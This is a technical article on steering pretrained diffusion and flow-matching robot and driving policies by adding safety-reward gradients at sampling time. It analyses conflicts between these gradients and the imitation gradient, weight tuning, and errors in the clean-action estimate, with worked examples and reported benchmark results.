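# Conflict between imitation and safety-reward gradients when steering a pretrained generative policy

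## How a reward gradient steers a pretrained policy

A generative policy controls a robot or a vehicle by sampling actions based on sensor readings. It samples from a probability distribution that it learned from recorded examples. Engineers often want such a policy to meet a safety requirement that the examples did not cover. One way to do this without retraining is to add the gradient of a safety reward to each sampling step. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the action raises the reward fastest. The sampler then follows the sum of two directions, one toward actions that resemble the examples and one toward actions that score as safe. When the two directions oppose each other, the resulting movement can be unsafe, unlike anything a demonstrator did, or both.

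The technique came from image generation, but most of the work on this problem concerns robot arms, navigation and driving. For example, a robot arm has to fetch a mug from the back of a table. People trained it by steering it remotely a few hundred times, and the arm curved in from the left in some demonstrations and from the right in others. After training, someone puts a tall box on the table, blocking the left-hand route, and none of the demonstrations included the box.

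### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning turns recordings like these into a policy. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. Each recorded moment pairs an observation (camera images, joint angles) with the action the person took, and training adjusts the network's weights until the network reproduces the action from the observation. Nothing in this procedure defines a collision, so the policy avoids obstacles only to the extent that the demonstrators avoided similar ones in similar places. *Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) starts from the premise that a new obstacle or workspace limit can make the task differ from the one demonstrated, so training does not guarantee safety at run time. *ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a slight deviation carries the robot to states that no demonstrator visited, where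 the policy is less reliable and the next error is likely to be larger.

A network that outputs a single action per observation also has trouble with the mug, because it averages the left-hand and right-hand curves into a path up the middle, which nobody demonstrated. A generative policy avoids this by representing a distribution p(a | o) over actions a given the observation o, with a separate peak, or mode, for each way of doing the task. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) tested this on a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it on either side. The policy approached from left and right about equally often and kept to one side within each run. Two earlier methods favoured one side, and a third did not keep to either.

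The action is usually a chunk, a short sequence of future commands. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, takes a new observation and samples another chunk. A chunk of sixteen time steps with seven commands each is a point in a 112-dimensional space, and the gradients discussed below are vectors in that space.

### From noise to an action chunk

A diffusion policy learns to undo noise. During training, the procedure takes a demonstrated chunk, adds a random amount of Gaussian noise, and asks the network to predict the noise that it added. At run time the policy starts from a chunk of pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of K steps. In the notation of Chi and colleagues, with the step number k counting down to zero,

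aₖ₋₁ = α · (aₖ − γ · ε(o, aₖ, k) + fresh noise),

where ε is the network's prediction and α and γ follow a fixed schedule. Their real-robot version used 100 noise levels in training and 10 steps at run time, which took about a tenth of a second per chunk.

The predicted noise, with its sign reversed and rescaled by a known factor, approximates the gradient of log p(a | o) with respect to the action at the current noise level. This gradient, known as the score, points in the direction that increases the action's probability under the policy fastest. We call it the imitation gradient. Each denoising step therefore moves the action, with some noise, toward higher log-probability under the policy.

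Flow matching reaches the same end by a smoother route. Training draws a noise sample z and a demonstrated chunk a, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and forms the point (1 − t)·z + t·a on the straight line between them. The network learns to predict the velocity a − z from that point. To produce an action, the policy starts at noise and takes small steps of size δ along the predicted velocity v, as *PreferenceFlow* (2026) sets out:

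aₜ₊δ = aₜ + δ · v(o, aₜ, t).

A straight line connects each training pair, but a sample at run time may follow a curve because, at each point, the network has learned the average velocity of all the lines passing through that point.

Velocity and score carry the same information. For straight lines from Gaussian noise, v = (aₜ + (1 − t)·s) / t, where s is the score at time t, so adding a vector to one is equivalent to adding a rescaled vector to the other. Following the current velocity straight to the end also gives an estimate of the finished action at each step, aₜ + (1 − t)·v. This clean-action estimate matters for steering because a safety reward usually makes sense only for an action that the robot could carry out.

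### Adding the reward gradient

Let r(a) be a safety reward. For the arm, it could be a score that falls as the planned path comes closer to the box. Steering needs a target that keeps the policy's knowledge of how to reach for a mug while favouring high r. The usual choice is the tilted distribution

q(a) = p(a) · exp(w · r(a)) / Z,

where w is the guidance weight, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and the observation o drops out of the notation for brevity. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

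log q(a) = log p(a) + w · r(a) − log Z.

Z does not depend on a, so its gradient is zero, and

∇ log q(a) = ∇ log p(a) + w · ∇r(a).

A sampler that follows the gradient of the policy's log-probability can follow the gradient of the tilted log-probability instead by adding w times the reward gradient.

The imitation gradient supplies what the demonstrations contain and the reward leaves out, such as how to approach a handle, which joint motions are smooth, and where the mug is. It is stronger where the demonstrators agreed more closely. Suppose the policy's distribution over sideways position at some point on the route is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the weighted reward has a constant sideways slope of 1 per centimetre. The tilted distribution is then the same bell curve shifted sideways by σ², so the arm moves over by 1 cm on average if the demonstrators' positions had a standard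 deviation of 1 cm, and by 16 cm if it was 4 cm.

The reward gradient provides information about the box. Computing it requires no demonstrations, only a reward that is differentiable with respect to the action. It does not measure whether the resulting movement is a sensible way to fetch a mug.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, developed the method for images, building on earlier derivations. They called it classifier guidance because the reward was the log-probability that a separate classifier gave to the wanted label, such as a breed of dog. They noted that multiplying the classifier's gradient by a factor s amounts to raising the classifier's probability to the power s. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, applied the idea to planning. Their model generated a whole trajectory of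 states and actions at once, and they shifted each denoising step along the gradient of the total predicted reward. The trajectory model contained no reward, so one trained model could serve several tasks in the same environment.

The identity also works in reverse. If one model generates ordinary behaviour and another generates preferred behaviour, the difference between their scores is a reward gradient. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) trained a network to match that difference in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*. They applied the method to the image generator Stable Diffusion and a safer version of it, and obtained a reward that scored violent and hateful images lower than harmless ones. The method can therefore provide a steering signal when a safer model is available but a formula for safety is not.

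The identity is exact for finished actions, but a sampler spends nearly all its steps on unfinished ones. *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct second term for those steps as the gradient of log E[exp(w · r(a)) | aₜ], where the expectation averages over all the finished actions that the noisy chunk aₜ could still become. This average takes a lot of computation, so common methods approximate it by evaluating r once, at the clean-action estimate.

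### Why leave the weights alone

A run-time correction leaves the original policy intact, and an operator can remove it when the box is gone. The alternative is to retrain the policy with boxes on the table. *VG-Steer* (Bucker, Anantharam et al., 2026) describes retraining as impractical as a general solution, since it would mean collecting hundreds of demonstrations per task in each new environment. *OmniGuide* (Song, Le et al., 2026) adds that fine-tuning a large general-purpose policy risks degrading its existing abilities.

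An engineer can also train for safety from the start by adding a penalty to the imitation loss. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang et al., 2025) reports that driving planners built this way often suffer from competing objectives and poor safety, partly because the data seldom show how to recover from a mistake. Imitation and safety still compete under steering, but they do so when the policy acts rather than during training, so an engineer can adjust the balance without changing the model.

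### Steering in manipulation and driving

Song and colleagues steer pretrained robot policies in nearly the same situation as the arm and the box. At each sampling step, their method computes the clean-action estimate and uses a model of the arm's geometry to convert it into the path that points on the robot would take. It then uses a map built from depth images to look up the distance from that path to the nearest obstacle. The penalty is minus the logarithm of this distance, so the push away from a surface is inversely proportional to the distance, and it acts only within a set range. The method backpropagates the gradient to the noisy chunk, caps its size, multiplies it by a constant weight and adds it to the policy's velocity.

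They report that the share of episodes without a collision rose from 7.0% to 81.0%. In their simulated kitchen, a single contact between the robot's body and the fixed furniture made an episode unsafe. They tracked safety separately from task success because a policy could bump into the furniture repeatedly and still score well on the task.

Zheng and colleagues trained a driving planner on a million scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark of real driving. The planner generates eight seconds of future motion for the car and its nearest neighbours together, about twenty times a second. At run time, an engineer can add any of four penalties: for closeness to other vehicles, leaving the drivable area, discomfort, and departing from a target speed. Each penalty acts as a negative reward in the tilted distribution, and the method evaluates it at the clean-action estimate.

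In one of their scenes, a vehicle approaches from behind, and with the collision penalty alone the car veers off the road to avoid it. With the drivable-area penalty added, the car stays on the road and still avoids the other vehicle. The collision penalty contained no information about roads, and although the policy had learned about them from human driving, its imitation gradient was evidently too weak in this scene to keep the car in its lane.

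The paper's evidence for guidance consists of individual scenes like that one. On nuPlan's main test, with the surrounding traffic replayed from recordings, the planner scored 89.87 out of 100, against 88.89 for the best earlier learned planner and 93.53 for the recorded human drivers. But the benchmark tables list no guided variant, so they do not show how often guidance prevents a collision or causes some other fault. The paper reports that penalties worked best when their gradients were smooth and similar in size across situations, acted only near a potential collision, and steered positions rather than speeds or accelerations.

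They also report that learned planners, including their own, have trouble with large sideways movements, which they attribute mostly to training data in which people drive straight ahead and rarely swerve. A collision penalty often favors swerving, but a policy trained on such data gives swerves little probability. Its imitation gradient will therefore tend to pull the car back toward the lane when the reward gradient pushes it out.

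### What counts as a conflict

Two gradients g and h conflict when their inner product g · h is negative. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle φ between them,

cos φ = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖),

which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (directly opposed). The sign matters because of what a small step does. Moving an action a short distance η along g changes the quantity that h measures by about η · (g · h). If that number is negative, a step that makes the action more typical of the demonstrations also makes it less safe, and a step toward safety makes it less typical.

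Suppose a point on the arm's planned path is to the right of the demonstrated left-hand curve but still too close to the box. In (rightward, forward) coordinates, the imitation gradient is (−2, 1), back toward the curve, and the reward gradient is (3, 1), away from the box. Their inner product is −6 + 1 = −5 and their cosine is about −0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 135 degrees. Both gradients have a forward component, toward the mug, but their sideways components point in opposite directions. The cosine doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths, but it does depend on the units of the action. Measuring the gripper's opening in millimetres instead of metres changes the angle between two gradients without changing anything about the robot.

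Papers on steering use the word "conflict" for three different situations. The example above is a conflict between the policy and a reward. It arises in action space, separately for every sample and at every denoising step, and it can vanish if the noise leads the arm round the right-hand side. This conflict is not always a sign of failure, because it also occurs at the peaks of the tilted distribution. The total gradient is zero at a peak, so the imitation gradient and the weighted reward gradient cancel exactly, and their cosine is −1 unless both are zero. Any compromise between imitation and safety ends in this kind of conflict, which is a problem only if the action at the balance point is unsafe or implausible.

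Two rewards can also conflict with each other, as when a collision penalty pushes a car toward the verge and a drivable-area penalty pushes it back. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) observes that existing steering methods generally combine several objectives into one weighted cost or a single reward, which hides such conflicts from the sampler. Yu, Cai and colleagues measure them with the average cosine over all pairs of reward gradients. Their term "misaligned" is broader than "conflicting" because it covers any two gradients that do not point in exactly the same direction, including pairs with a positive inner product. Their measure does not include the policy's own gradient, so a method that reconciles two penalties may still leave the car far from anything the policy learned if both penalties push it the same way.

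The last use of "conflict" concerns training. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) defined conflict by the same negative cosine, but between the gradients of two training losses with respect to the network's weights. They argued that this conflict is harmless on its own, because following the average gradient still lowers the average loss, but that it does harm when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the curvature is strong. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and because of the curvature, one task improves less and the other worsens more than the gradients predict.

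Several steering methods borrow tools from this literature and use the same formulas in a different setting. In training, a weight-space gradient is averaged over a batch of examples, and thousands of later steps can correct a bad one. A steering gradient applies to a single action, and the sampler has perhaps ten steps to finish that action before the arm moves.

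## What a weighted sum does when the two gradients oppose each other

Some of the harm that guidance does comes from errors in the reward gradient, but a weighted sum can also fail when both gradients are exact. Assume for now that they are, so that the sampler draws finished actions from the tilted distribution itself. At any smooth peak of log p(a) + w · r(a) that does not press against a limit of the action space,

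∇ log p(a) = −w · ∇r(a).

The equation for this balance contains the slopes of the two terms and the weight, but not the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, so the action can settle on either side of that boundary.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the arm has to pass the box at least 10 cm to the right of its usual line. Let a be its rightward offset in units of 10 cm, so an action is safe when a ≥ 1. The policy samples a from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so about 2% of its unguided samples are safe. The log-probability of a is −2a² plus a constant, which makes the imitation gradient −4a.

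Now add a quadratic penalty of ½w(1 − a)² for offsets below 1 and nothing above. The weighted reward gradient below 1 is w(1 − a), and setting it equal to 4a gives

a = w / (4 + w).

With a weight of 4, the two gradients balance at 0.5, half the required distance, and with a weight of 36 they balance at 0.9. No finite weight moves the balance to the boundary at 1, because the penalty's push falls to zero there while the pull back toward the pretrained policy still has a strength of 4.

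An engineer can change the shape of the penalty. A hinge penalty, equal to w(1 − a) below the boundary and zero above it, keeps its full slope up to a = 1, and any weight of 4 or more puts the peak exactly at 1. The peak is then a sharp corner, so the balance equation does not apply to it. A linear reward, w · a, has the same slope everywhere, including the safe region. It shifts the whole bell curve by w/4, so a weight of 4 centres the curve on 1.

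| Reward | Weight | Most likely offset | Unsafe samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Quadratic penalty | 4 | 0.5 | 91% |
| Quadratic penalty | 36 | 0.9 | 63% |
| Quadratic penalty | 396 | 0.99 | 26% |
| Hinge penalty | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| Hinge penalty | 16 | 1 | 28% |
| Linear reward | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Linear reward | 16 | 4 | about one in a billion |

The most likely offset is a poor guide to the share of unsafe samples. With the linear reward and a weight of 4, the most likely offset is exactly on the boundary and half the samples are unsafe. The hinge penalty gives the same most likely offset, but three quarters of its samples are unsafe, because the policy's bell curve is much higher on the unsafe side.

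Larger weights reduce the unsafe share but also increase the average offset, by an amount that depends on the reward. Under the linear reward, a weight of about 8.7 brings the unsafe share down to 1% and moves the average offset to 2.2, or 22 cm. The unguided policy produces an offset that large less than once in 100,000 samples. Discarding the policy's unsafe samples and keeping the rest would give an average offset of only 1.2. The two penalties slowly approach that ideal as the weight grows, but a sampler with few steps cannot use a very large weight. With a step size of 0.1, plain gradient ascent on the quadratic example no longer converges to the balance point once the weight exceeds 16.

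### A fixed exchange rate

The weight determines how large a drop in log-probability a given reduction in the penalty can offset. Under the quadratic penalty with a weight of 4, moving the arm from an offset of 0.5 to 1 lowers the log-probability by 1.5, which makes the action about 4.5 times less likely, but removes a penalty of only 0.5. The sum is therefore higher at the unsafe offset of 0.5, so the sampler favours it.

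*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* calls the trade-off in a weighted sum a "finite exchange rate" and illustrates it with a delivery robot that should stay off lawns unless the alternative is a kerb it cannot climb. Suppose the engineer sets the penalty for one kerb equal to the penalty for 20 metres of lawn. The robot then correctly crosses 10 metres of grass to avoid a kerb, but if avoiding the kerb means crossing 30 metres, the kerb has the lower penalty. A fixed weight can preserve the priority only if the engineer knows in advance how large each penalty can get. The example trades one penalty against another, but the arithmetic is the same when one of the two quantities is log-probability.

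The opposite error is to make the policy safer but worse at its task. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) measured both effects on a simulated arm that had to take a small cube from a shelf, with obstacles that were absent from training. Over 150 tasks, the unguided policy reached its goal in 75.3% of attempts and collided in 80.0%. Gradient guidance cut collisions to 0.7%, but the arm then reached its goal in only 32.0% of attempts, as it moved away from the obstacles and often from the cube too.

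Bhattacharya and colleagues found a similar loss on a reaching task with an added preference for keeping the gripper pointing down. The unguided arm ended within 10 cm of its target in 98.9% of attempts. Weak guidance lowered that to 70.0% and did not increase the share of attempts that met both the position and orientation targets. Guidance ten times stronger raised that share from 2.2% to 6.7%, but the arm reached the target position in only 7.8% of attempts. Other settings did worse. They attribute this failure to an inaccurate reward gradient, so the result does not show how much reaching success would have fallen with an exact one.

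A third test came closer to isolating the tradeoff. A planar agent had to avoid obstacles while staying near a preferred height, and a single weighted sum of the two costs guided it. At the weakest of five guidance strengths, 31.3% of the sampled action chunks collided. At the two strongest, none did, but the average height error had fallen only from 0.194 to 0.150, against a target of 0.05. No setting met both requirements on any of 150 chunks. But the height error was still falling at the strongest setting, and the sweep varied the strength of the whole sum rather than the ratio between the two costs, so a different ratio might have done better.

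### One weight in different states

The policy pulls back harder where the demonstrators agreed more closely, so the weight that works changes from state to state. If the policy's standard deviation is 0.25 instead of 0.5, a linear reward with a weight of 4 moves the average offset only to 0.25, and reaching 1 takes a weight of 16. Where the standard deviation is 0.5, a weight of 16 moves the average offset to 4, which is 40 cm, or eight standard deviations, from the arm's usual line.

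A single reach can contain both situations. People may take many routes through open space and then converge on nearly the same approach to the handle. A weight that gets the arm past the box in open space may be too weak near the handle, and a weight chosen for the approach to the handle may fling the arm sideways in open space.

Choosing a separate weight for each scene can help, but it doesn't make guidance reliable in every scene. Bhattacharya and colleagues did this for six obstacle layouts in their planar task, and the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision still ranged from 7% to 100%. Guidance did well where one safe corridor dominated and badly where the only safe route was a narrow passage that the policy rarely used. The low scores may reflect both the scarcity of plausible safe actions and the approximate gradients used for guidance.

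### Between two modes

When the policy has two modes, the two gradients can balance at an action that the policy rightly makes unlikely. Suppose a mobile robot has learned to pass a pillar on either side. The distribution of its sideways offset a has two equal peaks, at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the pillar occupies every offset within 0.4 of zero. Two people now stand near the routes, one on the outer side of each. The safety reward, −½a², covers the people but not the pillar, and is highest midway between them.

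The peaks of the tilted distribution lie close to ±16 / (16 + w). A weight of w = 16 moves them to ±0.5, still outside the pillar. A weight of 48 moves them to ±0.25, inside the pillar, where the policy's probability density is about 1/90 of its peak value. Above a weight of 240, the two peaks merge into one at the centre of the pillar, where the policy's density is about 1/1,500 of its peak value. Both gradients are accurate throughout, but only the policy contains information about the pillar, and a large enough weight overrides it.

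A linear reward instead pushes both peaks to the right. With a weight of 12, it moves the left-hand peak from −1 to −0.25, into the pillar, and the right-hand peak from 1 to 1.75. The right-hand peak then holds about 26 billion times as much probability as the left, so a sampler that draws correctly from the tilted distribution almost always goes right. But a sampler that has already committed to the left and then follows the local gradient climbs to the nearest peak, which is in the pillar, and stops there. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out the same limitation in samplers that enforce safety by continuous correction, and their own method adds some noise back to an action so that it can change modes.

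### Leaving the demonstrated data

In a space of a hundred or more dimensions, most directions lead to movements that no person would make. The demonstrated actions occupy a thin, curved region, usually called the data manifold. *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (2026) splits the guidance near this region into parts along and perpendicular to it. Guidance along the manifold changes one plausible action into another. The outward perpendicular part opposes what the model has learned and moves the action off the manifold, by an amount that grows continuously with the size of that part.

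Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, analyse when the outward push wins. Let d be a planned trajectory's distance from the manifold, F the outward part of the safety force, C an upper bound on the length of the policy's score near the manifold, and R a bound on a curvature term. They prove that if

d · (F − C) > R / 2,

then, for a small enough step, the expected squared distance from the manifold increases. The proof expands the squared distance to second order. The safety force contributes d · F, the policy can offset at most d · C of it, and the sampler's random noise contributes a term no larger than R / 2 in size. They call the result manifold rupture: a plan may satisfy the safety condition locally and still be one that the robot cannot physically follow.

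In the bell-curve example, the pull grows in proportion to distance, so it always balances a steady outward push at some point, however far out. If the pull has an upper bound, a steady push that exceeds it need not be balanced anywhere near the data. Exceeding the bound is sufficient for samples to drift away but not necessary, because the bound is the strongest pull the policy could ever exert, and the actual pull may be weaker.

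Yang and colleagues could not check the condition directly because the outward part and the curvature are hard to compute, so they compared the full length of the safety force with the length of the policy's score. They did this in a maze with one circular hazard near a narrow corner. The safety force was longer than the score at least once in each of 100 episodes. Among the states where the safety mechanism was active, the median ratio of force to score was 78.7 and the largest exceeded 4,000. A long force does no harm in this sense if it runs exactly along the manifold, but at a ratio of 78.7, an outward tilt of less than one degree is enough to make its outward part longer than the whole score.

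In the maze experiments, such a plan could do worse than an unguided one when a robot executed it. The unguided planner reached the goal without a collision in 52% of episodes. SafeDiffuser, an earlier planner that corrects every denoising step to satisfy a safety condition, succeeded in only 36%, although its plans kept a small distance from the hazard. Wall collisions rose from 26% to 40%, and the robot still entered the hazard in 23% of episodes, compared with 21% without correction. Classifier guidance also succeeded in 52%, but it barely changed the planned distance from the hazard, so this result reveals little about strong guidance.

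Yang and colleagues' own planner does not add the gradients. It builds a graph of typical states and the transitions between them from the demonstrations, deletes the unsafe states, finds a shortest route through the rest, and uses the diffusion model only to fill in short segments between neighbouring states. It succeeded in 98% of episodes. They expect it to be hard to extend to manipulation, where two similar arm positions may allow quite different next moves depending on the object and the contact.

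### The angle during sampling

Those measurements concern the size of the two vectors. No published work appears to report the angle between a robot policy's score and a safety-reward gradient during sampling, so we don't know how often the two oppose each other or at which noise levels.

The closest evidence comes from image and video models. *Token Perturbation Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2025) added known noise to images and compared it with several guidance methods' corrections. For two of the methods, including the widely used classifier-free guidance, the correction was nearly perpendicular to the true noise at every noise level. However, these corrections come from differences between a model's own predictions, not from a separate reward. *Reward Lightning* (2026) measured conflict between the gradients of an adversarial loss and a preference reward during the training of a video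 generator. The average cosine between them was −0.14 and −0.06 with two conventional kinds of reward model, and 0.41 when both objectives used a shared network. Those gradients are taken with respect to the network's weights, so they do not measure conflict within a single action.

The two gradients can directly oppose each other in an important coordinate even when their cosine over the whole action chunk is near zero. Suppose a chunk has 112 coordinates and the imitation gradient is equally large in all of them. If the reward gradient acts only on the coordinate that decides whether the arm hits the box, and opposes the imitation gradient there, the cosine is only about −0.09. A useful measurement would therefore have to compare the gradients separately for different parts of the action as well as for different noise levels.

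### Tuning the weight

Engineers can tune the weight, and well-chosen guidance often helps. *Guided Action Flow* (2026) steered an unchanged robot policy with the gradient of a learned value function and raised success by 25 percentage points across three tasks. Guidance in random directions lowered success by 13.3 points, so the gain depended on the direction of the guidance. However, the value function scored expected performance, which probably conflicts with the demonstrations less often than avoiding a new obstacle does.

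For collision avoidance, *CAPE* (2025) describes a trade-off in which strong guidance pushes samples away from the learned distribution and weak guidance fails to prevent collisions. Part of the difficulty comes from differences in gradient scale, which engineers can remove. *GuidedWAM* (2026), a driving method, normalises each penalty's gradient before weighting it and scales the total correction to the size of the policy's own velocity. The weights then set the penalties' relative importance instead of compensating for differences in scale, but they still don't identify the safety boundary. *GuidedWAM* also applies guidance only in a middle range of noise levels, leaving the last steps to the policy.

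A weight tuned in simulation may also work poorly on a real robot. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) compared two ways of steering the same kind of policy, tuning the strength of each in simulation and then using it unchanged on a real robot. Guidance computed directly from a critic's gradient did 16 percentage points worse than guidance from a separately trained network, and the paper concludes that the direct method would have needed recalibration on the robot. A tuned fixed weight can be enough when the scale of the costs is stable. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* reports that one matched a priority-based update on a manipulation task, though over a narrower range of settings.

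### Adapting the weight

A controller can instead choose the weight at each denoising step. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, did this for a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. Their weight sets how strongly the written reasoning steers each step, not how much a safety reward counts, but choosing it is a similar problem. On training scenes, they tried every candidate weight for one step, let the model finish the plan, and scored the result against the recorded drive. They then trained small networks to predict these scores, with a penalty for departing from a reference weight.

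In 300 simulated scenes, the adaptive controller completed 262 without an at-fault collision or leaving the road, compared with 252 for the model's default weight and 254 for the reference weight. It had 7 at-fault collisions, compared with 13 for the default weight and 10 for the reference weight. With one run per scene, a lead of eight or ten scenes is modest. For the same underlying model, the best constant weight was 0.5 in the simulator and 0.75 on a separate benchmark of real driving. The method also needs recorded drives with a good outcome, and an engineer facing a new obstacle may not have any.

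Image generation gives a comparable result. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) reports an average score of 56.1 with an adaptive steering strength and between 54.0 and 54.5 with five fixed strengths. Most of the gain came from one of its three benchmarks, and on each of the other two the adaptive strength only matched the best fixed one.

Adaptation can also explicitly limit how far the steered policy may depart from the original. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) trains a small network to shift the noise from which a policy starts, and limits the average squared size of the shift. Whenever the shift exceeds this limit, a multiplier on the penalty for shifting rises, so training gives more weight to staying close to the original noise distribution relative to reward.

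A limit on departure helps keep actions plausible, but it rules out the nearest safe action when that action lies beyond the limit. The bell-curve example shows both effects. A common measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a bell curve with standard deviation σ shifted by m equals m² / (2σ²). A limit of 0.5 therefore allows a shift of exactly one standard deviation. The permitted weight changes with σ, from 2 at σ = 0.5 to 4 at σ = 0.25, but the average offset reaches only 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, and both are unsafe. Centring the samples on the boundary would take a divergence of 2 in the first case and 8 in the second, both above the limit.

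*CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also adapts a weight under a constraint, but the constraint preserves exploration instead of limiting departure from a pretrained policy. During reinforcement learning, the method blends a frozen policy that explores widely with one that learns to earn reward. At each denoising step, the sampler adds the two policies' noise or velocity predictions in the proportions 1 − w and w, so a weight of 1 uses the reward-trained policy alone. The method adjusts w to raise the estimated value of the actions while keeping the blend at least a set distance from the reward-trained policy.

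On a simulated running task, the only task compared, the adaptive weight produced higher final returns than the two fixed weights tested, 0.8 and 0.98, with each of two learning algorithms. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the best weight varies substantially between tasks and that tuning for a particular task can still outperform their adaptive rule.

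## Why the reward gradient is often wrong while the action is still noisy

Adjusting the weight changes the size of the reward gradient, but not the point where the sampler computes it. For most of the sampling process, the action is still noisy and could become many different finished actions, so the sampler scores a stand-in for them. If the stand-in is poor, the gradient can point in the wrong direction, and changing the weight won't correct that.

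### The exact term and its two shortcuts

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derived the guidance that each noise level needs. Take the tilted distribution over finished actions, with the weight absorbed into r for brevity, and add noise to it in the same way that training adds noise to demonstrations. The density of a noisy action aₜ is then

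qₜ(aₜ) = ∫ p(aₜ | a) · p(a) · exp(r(a)) da / Z = pₜ(aₜ) · E[exp(r(a)) | aₜ] / Z.

The second step uses Bayes' rule, and the expectation is over the finished actions that aₜ could become. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives the policy's score plus the gradient of log E[exp(r(a)) | aₜ].

Because the expectation is expensive to compute, most samplers simplify this term twice:

log E[exp(r(a)) | aₜ] ≈ E[r(a) | aₜ] ≈ r(E[a | aₜ]).

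The first simplification drops the logarithm and the exponential and keeps the average reward, which is accurate when the weight is small. By Jensen's inequality, the average reward never exceeds the exact value, and it falls far below when a few of the possible finished actions are much better than the rest. The second simplification replaces the average reward with the reward of the average action, which is the clean-action estimate. This reward can be too high or too low.

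Some methods avoid one or both simplifications by training an extra network on noisy inputs. Janner and colleagues trained a network with a squared-error loss to predict a trajectory's total reward from a noisy version of the trajectory. Lu and colleagues point out that such a network converges to the average reward, so it makes only the first simplification. The classifier that Dhariwal and Nichol trained on noisy images would give the exact term with unlimited data and capacity. Methods that need no extra training make both simplifications. In *Understanding and Improving Training-Free Loss-Based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue theoretically that these methods are more susceptible to misaligned gradients than classifier guidance is. However, an engineer can use them on the day the box appears, because they need only a formula for the distance to it.

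### Two modes and an obstacle

Suppose a policy can pass an obstacle on either side. Its finished actions have two equally likely modes, at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The obstacle covers −0.4 to 0.4, and the reward is −10 inside it and 0 outside.

At the start of sampling, the noisy action carries no information about the outcome, so the clean-action estimate is the average of the two modes, 0, which is in the middle of the obstacle and has a reward of −10. But only 2.3% of the policy's finished actions hit the obstacle, so the exact value is log(0.977 + 0.023 · e⁻¹⁰), or about −0.02.

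The error can also hide a danger. Suppose only actions between −0.4 and 0.4 are safe, and all others have a reward of −10. The estimate is still 0, which is now safe, but 97.7% of the finished actions are unsafe.

| Situation | Exact value | Average reward | Reward at the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle between the modes | −0.02 | −0.23 | −10 |
| Safe gap between the modes | −3.8 | −9.8 | 0 |

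The reward in this example is a step, which has no useful gradient, so an engineer would replace it with a smooth cost function that peaks at the obstacle's centre. If this function is symmetric, its slope at 0 is zero and it gives no direction. This is harmless at the first step, where the exact gradient is also zero. The smooth cost does harm a little later, when the estimate has moved slightly off centre and is on the steep side of the cost.

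Halfway through sampling in a flow model (t = 0.5), about 22% of the noisy actions still have an estimated final action inside the obstacle, roughly ten times the share that will end there. For example, a noisy action at 0.1 has an estimate of 0.18, so the sampler would push it hard to prevent a collision even though the probability of one is about 3.5%.

### The general argument

Bhattacharya and colleagues explain the failure in general terms. For a small weight, they reduce the exact term to the average of the cost gradient over all the finished actions still possible. (Strictly, this leaves something out, because moving the noisy action also changes how likely each finished action is.) Guidance then replaces the average gradient with the gradient at the average action. The two are equal for any spread of outcomes only if the cost is quadratic across them. For other costs L, a second-order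 expansion around the estimate â gives

E[L(a)] − L(â) ≈ ½ ⟨∇²L(â), Cov(a | aₜ)⟩,

which is half the curvature of the cost multiplied, direction by direction, by the spread of the possible finished actions.

The spread and the curvature both tend to be large when guidance is most needed. The spread is widest at high noise, when several ways of doing the task are still possible. The curvature grows as the engineer sharpens the cost function to match the real boundary between touching the box and missing it, and it grows without bound as the cost function approaches a hard constraint. A more accurate cost function therefore makes the gradient at the estimate less reliable. Yu and colleagues also find that the error depends on curvature and remaining uncertainty, and that it shrinks toward the end of sampling.

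Janner and colleagues' network takes the noisy trajectory directly, so Bhattacharya and colleagues are too broad in attributing this substitution to every gradient-guidance method. But the problem extends beyond gradients. Sequential Monte Carlo samplers keep a population of noisy actions, copy the promising ones and drop the others, and Bhattacharya and colleagues note that these samplers also score each noisy action by its estimate.

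A robot arm with seven joints can usually bring its gripper to the same point in many postures, such as with the elbow up or swung to the side. Bhattacharya and colleagues computed two postures that put the gripper within 0.02 mm of the same point and were both local minima of a cost on the gripper's orientation. Averaging their joint angles gave a posture with the gripper 31 cm from the target. If both postures are equally likely under the policy, guidance computes its gradient at the average, where the gradient has no consistent relation to the gradient at either posture.

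They use this to explain why guidance failed on their task of reaching a point with the gripper held downward. The example supports that explanation better for position than for orientation, because the gripper's orientation differs by 75 degrees between the two postures, so the postures cannot both meet the task's tolerance of about 21 degrees. They constructed the pair with inverse kinematics, which solves for joint angles that reach a given point, so the example shows that such an average can occur but not how often the policy's estimates fall between two postures.

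### How a strong push spoils the next prediction

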